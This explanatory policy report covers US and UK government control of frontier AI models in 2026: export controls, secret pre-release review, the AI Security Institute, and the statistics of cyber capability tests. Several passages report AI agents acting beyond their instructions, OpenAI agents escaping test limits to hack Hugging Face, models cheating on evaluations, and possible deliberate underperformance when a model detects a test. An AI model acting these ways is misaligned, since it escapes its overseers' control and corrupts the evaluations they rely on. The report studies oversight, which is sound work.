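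It is less certain whether these powers extend to a chatbot. Rozenshtein considers a model's weights the clearest fit, since they are the technology itself. But the weights stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer uses the model, so a control on weights would mainly affect the company's foreign employees, some of whom might be needed to fix the problem. The government could argue that some of the model's answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are controlled technology. That argument would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters were inadequate, which was the point in dispute.

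It is also doubtful that using software remotely counts as an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. This suggests that many legislators thought existing law did not cover it. Rozenshtein still calls the legal framework plausible. BIS lifted the controls a week after Legion LegalTech sued, so the courts had little time to test the framework.

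### The staged release of GPT-5.6

Commerce did not send OpenAI such a letter. On 26 June OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 as a preview limited to a small group of trusted partners. It said it had shown the government its plans and the models' capabilities, limited the preview at the government's request, and told the government who the partners were. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called this "bad news" and said the company had planned an open launch. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) reports that OpenAI acted under pressure from the administration and that the government had vetted the partners.

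*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI "the green light" for a broad launch. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public the next day, after a thirteen-day delay that required no legal order. Two weeks before its own launch, OpenAI had seen what could happen to a company that refused such a request.

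The request to OpenAI is also evidence about why the government acted against Anthropic. Commerce sent Anthropic its letter during the dispute over military use of the company's models, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the letter. At that point the government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar abilities. OpenAI was not in the same dispute, so the later request to it suggests that officials were genuinely concerned about cyber risks. However, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a compulsory order after launch. The administration says it tried to persuade Anthropic first, which could explain the difference.

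### How far government tests informed the decisions

The public record contains no government test result that explains any of the four decisions.

| Decision | Reason given | Known part of a government test |
|---|---|---|
| 12 June: suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | A method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, reportedly found by Amazon | CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days earlier but had only a marginal part in the decision |
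| 26 June: limit GPT-5.6 to trusted partners | The government's request, with no published explanation | OpenAI showed officials the models' capabilities; no published test result |
| 30 June: lift the controls on Anthropic | Work by the company and the government to strengthen security | No published test result |
| 8 July: clear GPT-5.6 for broad release | None published | No published test result |

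The classified cyber benchmark could not have provided a settled threshold for these decisions, because it was not due until 1 August. Officials may have used an early version, and the NSA or another agency may have run tests that remain secret. But the government has not identified a score that Fable fell short of in June and reached by July. Without one, other developers can't tell what they would have to do to avoid the same restrictions.

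Amazon's reported role is reasonable in itself, because a company that hosts a model and has many security engineers is well placed to find a weakness, and a government should listen to it. But Amazon also competes with other AI companies and invests in Anthropic, so its report needed an independent check. CAISI could have provided one, and may have done so, but no official has said that it did.

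### The framework of August

The White House said on 3 August that it had completed the voluntary framework on time. It would not say what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. The next day, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies.

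Protect Democracy summarises Axios' reporting on the framework, which draws on accounts from people briefed on the meetings. The framework reportedly defines a covered model as a closed-source system with advanced capabilities that could threaten national security, without clearly defining either standard. For the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, restrict its own employees' access and log each use. Officials from several parts of the administration would carry out the review, with no single agency responsible for it.

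The framework reportedly leaves out open models, whose weights anyone can download. That makes some sense for a voluntary American scheme, since many of the strongest open models are Chinese and their developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA. But it also exempts American companies that publish weights. Nobody can recall a model once its weights are published, so a review before release is the government's only chance to act.

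Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the administration largely left open-source developers out of the preview. The large companies that attended could plan their releases around the rules, while a start-up that was not invited could not find out whether its next model might be covered.

The Super Intelligence Force, the coordinating body that Trump announced in October, may also have a role in these decisions. The Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026) names its leader as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton oversees the NSA, so he is well placed to influence the classified benchmark and the decisions based on it. But Executive Order 14409 predates the force and gives it no powers. It remains unclear whether the force reviews models or clears their release, though developers may still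 want its approval.

### Whether this amounts to licensing

De facto licensing means that developers need the government's consent to release a model even though no law requires it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that the administration's steps together created such a system, though no single step did. In its view, the administration now sets the standards, chooses who gets early access and decides when the public can have a model. Transformer reached much the same conclusion three days after the letter to Anthropic. Critics on the right were also worried. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, which favours light regulation, called the action "a significant escalation" in political and central control over advanced computing.

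The administration responds that companies take part voluntarily. The order explicitly states that it does not require licensing, and OpenAI agreed to a request. According to Sacks, the action against Anthropic was a last resort in an emergency and did not establish a general rule.

The critics have the better case for June and July. Anthropic refused a request and lost two products within days. OpenAI then accepted a request that its chief executive openly regretted, and launched the day after officials reportedly approved. A company in OpenAI's position would have behaved in much the same way if a statute had required a licence. The order's disclaimer changes little while the government can use export controls against a company that declines its requests.

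The evidence since August is weaker. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to a model called 3.5 Flash Cyber, but it may have done so willingly or under pressure. The framework reportedly doesn't cover open models, so any licensing system would apply only to developers of closed ones. Nobody outside the process knows whether a company has refused to take part since August, or what happened if one did. The administration could cite a refusal without consequences as good evidence that the framework is voluntary.

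Many of the critics accept that a government should be able to stop a dangerous release. Transformer argues that private companies should not decide alone what risks society bears, but calls the government's decision arbitrary because it followed no formal testing process and no agreed threshold. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and access to the courts.

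Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had called for something similar on 10 June, two days before the letter arrived. He proposed mandatory testing by a qualified third party for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. He wanted the government to be able to block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risk, with protection against political favouritism. In Rozenshtein's view, the letter lacked these protections because it applied no standard and relied on disputed technical facts.

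Others trace the defect to the order itself. Four days before the letter, Heath (2026) wrote in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and sought to bypass ordinary rulemaking and accountability. Michelle De Mooy, in an article that Protect Democracy (2026) filed with the court, warned that a process based on White House discretion could "harden into the permanent structure of frontier AI governance". The summer's events support this concern, since the administration approved partners and release dates for at least two companies before it finished writing the framework.

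### Attempts to see the framework

The order classifies the cyber benchmark, and officials treat the threshold as classified too. The order does not classify the voluntary framework. A White House official appeared to accept this in August, telling Axios that officials would not "broadcast" material to everyone just because it was unclassified. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision not to publish the framework "baffling" and objected to governing such an important technology by "secret, voluntary rules". Several senators wrote to the administration asking for information, according to the Center for American Progress, and a coalition of groups from the left and the right called for publication.

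On 7 August, Protect Democracy sent requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, BIS and the Treasury under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which lets anyone request federal records and sue if an agency refuses. It asked for the framework's text, the companies taking part and the legal authority for the programme, and for the same records on GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that the administration had set up under another part of the order. The cyber director's office replied that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources.

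The group sued all four agencies on 1 September and asked the court to order disclosure by the end of the month. It argued that companies were already submitting models under the secret rules, and that the records would be of little use once the decisions they concerned had been made. California state senator Josh Becker was among those who filed supporting declarations, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). California's legislature was then considering its own AI standards without knowing what the federal framework required.

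By mid-September the science office had produced 132 pages, almost entirely blacked out. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) found little in them beyond the names of two officials who had taken part in the discussions. Protect Democracy and the government then agreed on a narrower request. On 30 October the cyber director's office, responding for all four agencies, said it had found 30 records totaling 60 pages and would release none of them.

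The government had to provide an index of the records it was withholding, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes. The index lists a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, which supports the White House's claim that it met its deadline.

Another 28 records are messages in which officials told AI companies which trusted partners could have a covered model before its release. They are dated from 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview, to 17 September. Officials were therefore clearing partners five weeks before the framework was complete, and they continued for at least six weeks afterwards. According to the index, the partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the cyber director's office. It seems that companies proposed their own customers and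 officials decided which could have access.

The last record is a 24 May draft of the executive order, with discussion between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government identified this draft as its record on the legal authority for both the framework and GOLD EAGLE. A purely voluntary scheme may need little legal authority, since companies are free to show their products to officials. But if companies cannot in practice refuse, the government needs a law that allows it to make them wait. The index lists no separate document that identifies such a law.

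The letter says that disclosure "reasonably could be expected to cause grave damage to national security". The government also relies on a 2015 law that protects cybersecurity information shared by companies, on commercial confidentiality, and on privileges for legal advice and presidential communications. Secrecy is easier to justify for a list of partners, which could reveal a company's customers and show attackers which organisations hold a powerful model, than for all seven pages of the framework, which officials have already gone through with a group of companies. The national security exemption also applies only to properly classified records, which is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August.

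A judge could examine the framework privately and order the release of any part the exemptions do not cover. As of 6 November, the documents Bot Mutiny had reviewed contained no ruling on the government's claims.

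## The UK AI Security Institute: strong testing without statutory power

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes findings on frontier models, sometimes within days, but no law lets it act on them. US officials, by contrast, restricted frontier models in June 2026 without publishing a test result. AISI gets access to an unreleased model only if the developer agrees, and in September 2026 the White House interfered with that access.

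### Money, people and connections

The institute grew out of a 2023 meeting at 10 Downing Street between Rishi Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak told The Star that the pace of development had surprised even the company heads. The institute has stayed close to the prime minister's office. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, was also advising then prime minister Keir Starmer. Andy Burnham replaced Starmer in the week of 20 July (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) and gave the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, a seat at the Cabinet table.

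HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, published on 24 October 2026, included an additional £120 million for AISI's testing, research and work on technical standards. This is more than AISI's original £100 million of funding until 2030. Because the £120 million is a total, it is hard to say how much it will add to AISI's yearly budget, which was already several times CAISI's.

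AISI spends much of this on people who could earn more elsewhere. Leung and Geoffrey Irving, one of its best-known early recruits, had both worked at OpenAI. The institute also draws on the security services. When Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it in February 2025, he wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that its staff worked with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on models' abilities in sciences that have both civilian and military uses. He added that they also drew on the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ (Kyle, 2025). A year later Narayan said that AISI's new leaders had worked in national security assessment.

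Keeping such people is difficult even with a large budget. By October 2026, Irving was appearing before MPs as co-founder and chief scientist of an organisation called Resolution.

The renamed institute had a narrower remit. In 2023 the government had listed bias among the effects on society that the institute should measure. Kyle wrote that it would no longer focus on bias or freedom of speech, and would concentrate on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, and crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. He set up a team to work with the Home Office on studying criminal misuse. He also told the institute to test models from any country, whether open or closed.

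### What the tests have found

AISI's best-known result is its April 2026 evaluation of Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which found the model substantially more capable at cyber offence. Ministers quickly passed this finding on to business leaders in an open letter on 15 April, *AI cyber threats* (Kendall and Jarvis, 2026), and warned that AI could now do work that had previously required a small number of highly skilled criminals. Later that month Liz Kendall, the technology secretary, said the evaluation had made other governments keen to learn from the institute. Britain planned to publish best practice on evaluating models in July, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

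AISI also tests safeguards by trying to "jailbreak" models, which means finding inputs that make them answer requests they are supposed to refuse. In its December 2025 report, the testers succeeded against every system they tried. Chi Onwurah, the chair of the Commons science committee, put this result to Narayan in February 2026 and asked whether he was confident that Britain could cope with frontier systems. He replied that he "would never be in a position of complacency" and pointed to the quality of AISI's staff. That is a reasonable defence of the testers, whose skill revealed how weak the safeguards were, but it does not address the weakness itself.

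AISI also measures how long dangerous abilities take to spread. It gives open-weight and closed models the same cyber tests, then identifies the earlier closed model that each open-weight model matches. AISI found that two recent Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI's separate assessment of GLM-5.2 is consistent with AISI's finding.

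The shrinking gap between closed and open models limits how much AISI can achieve by working with developers. If AISI persuades Anthropic or OpenAI to fix a weakness in a closed model's safeguards, the fix protects the public from that model. But within about half a year, someone can probably download an open model with similar cyber abilities and remove its safeguards. Companies and hospitals can still use the months in between to repair their software.

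AISI also does work beyond scoring models before launch. It has run large experiments, published in *Science*, on how conversational AI persuades people. Its testers have also caught AI agents taking actions nobody had asked them to take.

### How a finding changes a model

AISI cannot order developers to change their models, so its influence depends mostly on their choosing to do so. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in April, Narayan (2026) stated that the institute had tested more than 30 models and that its findings led to "tangible changes to AI models before deployment", but he gave no examples. The total is a weak measure of recent work, since Hurel and colleagues had already counted 30 models assessed between 2023 and 2025.

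The developers' own accounts are better evidence, especially Anthropic's account of repairing its classifiers and the documents released with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. Companies have some reason to exaggerate, because a government tester's involvement makes a product look safer. But they have described particular attacks and repairs, and it would be odd for them to invent weaknesses in their own products.

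These examples nearly all concern safeguards, which a developer can often repair without giving up much. A finding that the model itself is too capable is much harder to act on, because the developer may have to delay the launch or limit which customers get access. Anthropic restricted access to Mythos Preview in April, but it announced the restriction before AISI published anything, and it had its own evidence of what the model could do. There is therefore strong evidence that AISI influences repairs to safeguards, but only weak evidence that it influences decisions about release.

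A developer can fix everything AISI finds and still lack reliable proof that its safety methods will work on more powerful systems. On 30 November 2026, Downing Street published a letter from the AI Security Institute (2026) to the prime minister, dated the day before. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reported the institute's view that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that no such proof exists.

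### No statute, and the reason ministers give

AISI is a directorate inside a government department. Parliament did not create it by statute and has given it no powers of its own, so it cannot require a developer to hand over a model or explain a test result, and it cannot stop a release.

Successive ministers have given the same reason for not giving the institute statutory powers. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether the government planned to do so, Clark (2025), in *AI Security Institute*, replied for the government that most AI systems should be regulated at the point of use, by the regulators that already know each field. On this view, health regulators should oversee a hospital's diagnostic tool and financial regulators should oversee a bank's lending model, whatever technology each uses.

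Narayan explained the reasoning at greater length on 25 February 2026, in evidence to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights (*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, 2026, uncorrected transcript). He argued that AI is a general-purpose method, closer to the internet than to a medicine. Existing law on data protection, equality and online safety applies to it as it would to any other technology, and regulators mostly check compliance after release. AISI adds an understanding of the models before release. Narayan thought this combination "an appropriate starting position".

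Baroness Chakrabarti asked him which British regulators could currently block an AI system because of risks in its design. He could name only the conditions that a 2025 data law sets for automated decisions. She observed that Britain had a system of prior approval for medicines but not for AI, and he didn't dispute it.

Regulation at the point of use makes sense for hospitals and banks, which are identifiable organisations that regulators already supervise. It works badly for the dangers AISI tests for, because someone who uses a model to break into a computer network or make a pathogen will not register with a regulator. The developer is therefore the last organisation the state can reach before the harm occurs. The government has accepted this reasoning in one area. Narayan told the committee that model developers would face distinct criminal liability over their systems' ability to create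 child sexual abuse material.

The ministers' wording also leaves room for an exception. Clark wrote of "most AI systems", and Narayan's April 2026 answer refers to the "vast majority". Frontier models are a tiny minority of AI systems, so a minister could keep to the general rule and still regulate them separately, as the Labour Party had promised to do.

### Whether voluntary status wins access

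One defence of the present arrangement is that developers give AISI access to their models precisely because it cannot punish them. When Onwurah asked in February 2026 about putting AISI on a statutory footing, Narayan came close to making this argument. He said that its access to models before release was unparalleled in the world and that he had seen no reason to think reform would improve it, though he would keep the question under review.

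The record up to the summer of 2026 gives this defence some support. In 2024 MPs were worried that developers were keeping unreleased models from the institute, but its access later became wider and deeper. A minister told the Commons on 20 May 2026 that AISI was one of the only laboratories in the world to have engaged with all the frontier companies before they deployed their models, according to an exchange published by Westminster Brief. Another minister told the Lords on 16 June that it had been one of a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and Fable before release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had also given AISI versions of their models with safeguards removed, which a company would hesitate to give a body that might use the results against it.

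This shows that a voluntary tester can get very good access, but not that developers cooperate because the arrangement is voluntary. They also get free work from some of the best testers in the world, and may hope that cooperation will make legislation seem unnecessary. CAISI is equally voluntary but has less money and fewer staff, and it has had less visible effect on the models. This suggests AISI's skill matters at least as much as its lack of powers.

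In September, Anthropic did not give AISI its new model, Mythos 5.1, for a reason that had little to do with trust. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model. Ruberry (2026) wrote in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that the company had declined to submit the model, and recorded British fears that only the US government would review frontier AI in future.

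Later reporting made it look less like Anthropic's own choice. On 24 September Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI not to share new models with AISI until the US government had tested them. A senior official told Politico that this was "because they're American companies" and that the policy covered every new frontier model. The aim was to ensure American systems were secure first. A British official confirmed the report (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). When Anthropic announced Mythos 5.1, it had said that the model was available only to a set of American organisations and that the company was working with the US government to extend access to others.

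OpenAI's behaviour in the same weeks complicates this account. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Cabinet Office spokesperson who said in early September that AISI had tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, the week before, ahead of its public release. American officials may already have finished with Astra by then, the request may have come later, or OpenAI may have taken a different view of what Washington wanted. The public evidence does not show which explanation is right.

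On 11 October the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request for the hold, and The Straits Times carried the news the next day in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Narayan had lobbied for the change, and credited a recent summit hosted by King Charles with bringing ministers and technology executives together. He was "very confident" that Britain would be able to test the latest models. But *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release* (Stan, 2026) reported that he would not promise that the access was permanent, saying that one had to be "clear-eyed" when "reliant on someone else's technology".

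The United States had also delayed British access to advanced models before. Liam Byrne, who chairs the Commons business committee, said on 8 July that it had done so in recent weeks, according to the transcript of the Business and Trade Committee's *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce* (2026). Commerce had lifted its order against Anthropic a week earlier.

A British statute would probably not have given AISI access to the model in September. Parliament could make testing a condition of selling a model in the United Kingdom, but Anthropic was not yet offering Mythos 5.1 there, so it would have lost nothing by withholding the model. Such a condition would be more effective once a developer wanted British customers, and it would give the company a legal reason to resist pressure from elsewhere. An American request with no published legal basis was apparently enough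 to keep the model from AISI, and Britain regained access through diplomacy. Narayan had argued in February that access was so good that no reform was needed, but that argument was much weaker by October.

### The promised bill

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The party won the election that year but had still not passed such a law more than two years later. In *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, Ritchie concedes that the promise relied heavily on hypothetical future abilities at the time. He argues that Mythos, which uncovered thousands of unknown security flaws, has since provided the missing justification. His argument fits AISI's evidence, since ministers cited the institute's tests of Mythos when they warned businesses in April.

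In government, ministers spoke of regulation at the point of use and said little about the handful of companies. They also had not checked thoroughly where existing law fell short. In 2023 a Commons committee had asked for an analysis of the gaps in AI regulation. When Onwurah asked Narayan in February 2026 whether anyone had completed one, he said he had not seen a single study of that kind. He described one gap the government had found, which was that the Online Safety Act did not cover some chatbots. The government was asking Parliament for powers to close it.

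The pressure grew after July, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets. Onwurah wrote to Narayan about the incident on 4 September. In her letter, the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked whether the government still thought voluntary commitments were sufficient or was considering statutory requirements. Later that month Byrne's committee, now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, invited the main developers to appear before it. The committee's *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026) lists several questions, including whether safety testing before release should be legally mandatory. In September a parliamentary committee also called for a dedicated AI bill, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international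 agreement on AI regulation* (2026).

Ministers changed their wording but made no commitment. On 23 September Narayan (2026) wrote to Byrne that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Three weeks later senior officials admitted to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee that the government had not decided how or when it would act. Byrne described this admission when announcing a long-term inquiry in the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

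His committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, then published *Guardrails for growth* (2026) on 18 November. The report identifies ten gaps in British arrangements, including the lack of statutory powers for access to models, independent verification of developers' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, mandatory reporting of incidents and a power to stop. It treats irreversible releases, such as open weights, separately. Seven of the committee's eleven members are Labour MPs, so Burnham could not easily dismiss the report as an opposition attack.

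Burnham has indicated that international principles on AI should come before a dedicated British bill, Business Quarter reported. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, made up of Commons committee chairs, that AI was approaching a "dangerous tipping point" and might soon improve itself without human direction (Self, *Burnham*, 2026). *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek these principles in a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

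There is a decent argument for this order. The leading developers are American and Chinese, and both countries belong to the G20. If Britain legislated alone, companies might release their models there late or not at all. Events in September had also just shown how easily American officials could cut AISI off.

But an agreement on principles would not give AISI a right to see any model. That would still need a statute, and if the UK waits for the G20, a bill cannot begin until some time in 2027. Developers would release many more models before Parliament voted. Parliament could legislate for access alone, without waiting for a treaty, and leave the harder question of who may stop a release until other countries have taken a position.

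### Who checks the institute

AISI answers to Parliament through ministers. Kyle promised in his letter of February 2025 to keep both Houses informed about its work, but that was a personal undertaking and he left the post later that year. No statute requires AISI to publish an annual report or tell Parliament which models it has tested. It still publishes a good deal, more than CAISI does about American models, but the institute and its ministers decide what to publish and when.

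AISI is part of a government department, so some general rules apply to it. The National Audit Office audits the department's accounts, which include AISI's spending. An audit can establish that AISI spent its money lawfully, but it reveals little about why AISI chose one set of tests over another. The Freedom of Information Act also covers AISI, but because AISI tests unreleased models, it could often invoke the exemptions for national security and commercial interests.

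It has also become harder to tell which department is responsible for AISI. Its website describes it as part of the Department of Science, Innovation and Technology. By September 2026 Narayan was a minister in both the Cabinet Office and the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, and the Cabinet Office defended AISI in the press. Being nearer the prime minister may give the institute more influence within government. It also means that two departments can each refer questions about a failure to the other.

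The institute's closeness to the companies it tests deserves more scrutiny than it has had. AISI has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, whose models it also evaluates. The Treasury's October package included a new AI Biosecurity Lab, separate from AISI, which will receive £100 million of public money and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. Neither arrangement is evidence that anyone has softened a test, and a tester that kept its distance from developers would learn much less. But the government now has more to lose if one of these companies objects to a finding.

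Onwurah raised a related case in her September letter. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, a public agency that funds research, much of it on AI. She called this a clear conflict of interest and asked whether some conflicts were too serious for recusal to solve.

MPs have had trouble getting the institute to meet them. In July 2026, Byrne's committee asked for a meeting, and AISI did not confirm the request until early September. It then offered a date during the party conference recess, when members would be away. Byrne wrote to AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, on 7 September, complaining that public institutions should not treat Parliament in this way (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*). He asked for an answer by 15 September and copied in Narayan.

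The delay may have been just poor scheduling in a small, busy organisation. But during those weeks the OpenAI agents' attack became public and Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1, and the committee could not question the officials who best understood both events.

De Zoete gave evidence in public on 13 October, about three months after the first request. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026) lists him on the last panel of the afternoon, beside the Cabinet Office's permanent secretary and a director general from the business department. Former employees of the AI companies had spoken first, followed by representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, so MPs could compare the companies' account of working with AISI to the institute's own. The committee cannot impose consequences for answers it dislikes, but it can keep asking,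 and it has left the inquiry open to return to questions that witnesses did not answer.

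## The joint UK and US test of Kimi K3: what a government test can establish

Any law that lets a test decide whether a model can be released depends on how much the test can prove. The British and American institutes' joint assessment of Kimi K3 is a useful case because they published their numbers within days. Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, released the model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July, four days before the weights were due.

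### What the institutes measured

Both tests concerned cyberattacks. The first, ExploitBench, is a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University. It contains 41 known flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and scores how far a model gets towards a working attack on each. The highest milestone is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker take over the target. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent. GLM-5.2, previously the open-weight model with the strongest cyber abilities, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 reached arbitrary code execution on none of the 41 flaws, while the most capable models reached it on an average of 20.

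The second test, called "The Last Ones", is a simulated company network of about 20 machines. The testers gave the model a foothold in the network, and it had to complete a chain of 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Kimi K3 got to step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 to step 11, and the most capable American models to step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole chain in one of its ten attempts. Four closed models had done so in earlier tests, and the best two had succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten.

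The institutes switched off the American models' system-level safeguards, and Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to build exploits or attack the simulated network. The scores therefore compare the models at close to their full capability. They are a poor guide to what the public can get from each model. Customers use the American models with the safeguards on, so someone who wants help with an attack may get further with Kimi K3, the weaker Chinese model.

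UK AISI and CAISI called the results preliminary. They ran only some of their cyber tests because of how Kimi K3 was hosted. Its overall cyber score is based on ExploitBench alone and has a wider margin of error than other models' scores. The simulated network had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. The institutes therefore concluded only that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it a way in.

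### Successes and failures

One completed run is enough to prove that a model has an ability under the conditions of the test. Kimi K3's nine failed attempts affect only the estimate of how reliable it is. Testers still have to check the record of each run before counting it, to make sure the success was real. In July 2026 UK AISI reported that models had cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score may partly reflect shortcuts that would not work outside the test.

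A model's failure at a task is much weaker evidence about its abilities than a success. The model may lack the ability, but it may also have failed because the prompts were weak, because it had too little time or computing power, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability.

Computing power is the best documented of these causes. UK AISI found in 2026 that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changed the agent's measured capability, the difficulty of the tasks it could solve, and how fast the frontier seemed to move. Kimi K3's average of 17 steps therefore applies to a limit of 100 million tokens. An attacker who runs the model on their own machines can set a higher limit.

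### How many failures are enough

A model can also fail a test by chance. Suppose it succeeds at a dangerous task with probability *p* on each independent attempt. The probability that it fails *n* times in a row is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Testers who see *n* failures in a row can calculate the largest *p* for which that result would still have a probability of at least 5 percent. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3 divided by *n*. This is the 95 percent upper bound on the success rate.

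If 60 out of 60 attempts fail, the bound is about 5 percent, and if 300 out of 300 fail, it is about 1 percent. The table also shows the tokens and time the attempts would take, assuming that each uses the full 100 million tokens allowed in "The Last Ones" and that the testers can finish 20 a day.

| Attempts, all failed | Upper bound on success rate | Tokens | Days of testing |
|---|---|---|---|
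| 10 | 26% | 1 billion | Half a day |
| 60 | 5% | 6 billion | 3 |
| 300 | 1% | 30 billion | 15 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 300 billion | 150 |

Suppose a law set its threshold at a success rate of 1 percent on one attack. Sixty failures would not show whether the model was above or below that threshold. The testers would need about 300, which on these assumptions would take half of the 30-day maximum in the American executive order. That covers only one task and one version of the model. If the developer altered the model halfway through, the earlier attempts would be weaker evidence, and the testers might have to start again. More computers would shorten the work, but someone would still have to check the results.

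Whether a model can be released would then depend on the wording of the law. If the law allows release unless tests show that the model has passed the threshold, a model with 60 failures can be released. If it requires evidence that the model is below the threshold, 60 failures are not enough and the model has to wait. A developer benefits from a short test window under the first rule, but has a reason to give testers more time under the second.

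A rate of 1 percent may also be too high, because an attacker who makes 300 attempts at that rate has a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once. The threshold should be much lower for an attack that software can easily repeat overnight than for one in which every attempt takes months of laboratory work. But the table shows how quickly the number of tests grows as the threshold falls. At some point a government can't establish a model's safety by counting failures, and has to rely on other evidence, such as how well the safeguards and monitoring work.

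The same arithmetic applies to the Kimi K3 results. Forty-one failures at arbitrary code execution give an upper bound of about 7 percent on the success rate, for flaws like those in ExploitBench and the set-up the institutes used. One success in ten on the simulated network is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 percent to about 45 percent. The institutes had good grounds for saying that Kimi K3 could complete the attack, but they could not have said with any precision how often it would succeed.

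None of these bounds accounts for mistakes in method. If the testers give the model poor instructions, 300 attempts will all share that flaw, and the bound will look precise but be wrong.

### What a benchmark score refers to

In February 2026, CAISI and another NIST laboratory addressed a related problem in a technical publication, which NIST's *New Report* summarises. The publication distinguishes two quantities that testers often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is a model's performance on the fixed set of questions in a test. Generalised accuracy is its performance across the larger population of similar questions from which the set might have been drawn. Estimates of generalised accuracy have a wider margin of error because they depend partly on which questions were included in the test. Two models can therefore differ clearly in benchmark accuracy without enough evidence to conclude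 that they differ in generalised accuracy.

Officials usually care about the second quantity, generalised accuracy. The 41 flaws in ExploitBench are already public, so the worry is about flaws that attackers have yet to find or use. A law that sets a threshold as a score on a named benchmark is easy to apply, but the choice of questions could determine whether a model near the threshold falls above or below it. Even generalised accuracy applies only to similar questions, so strong results on a browser engine are weak evidence of how a model would perform against a hospital's payment system.

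NIST recommends considering generalised linear mixed models to estimate generalised accuracy. These statistical models estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They often give narrower margins of error than a simple average but require more assumptions about the data. CAISI tried the method on 22 frontier models' results from three common benchmarks, and two of its findings are relevant to thresholds.

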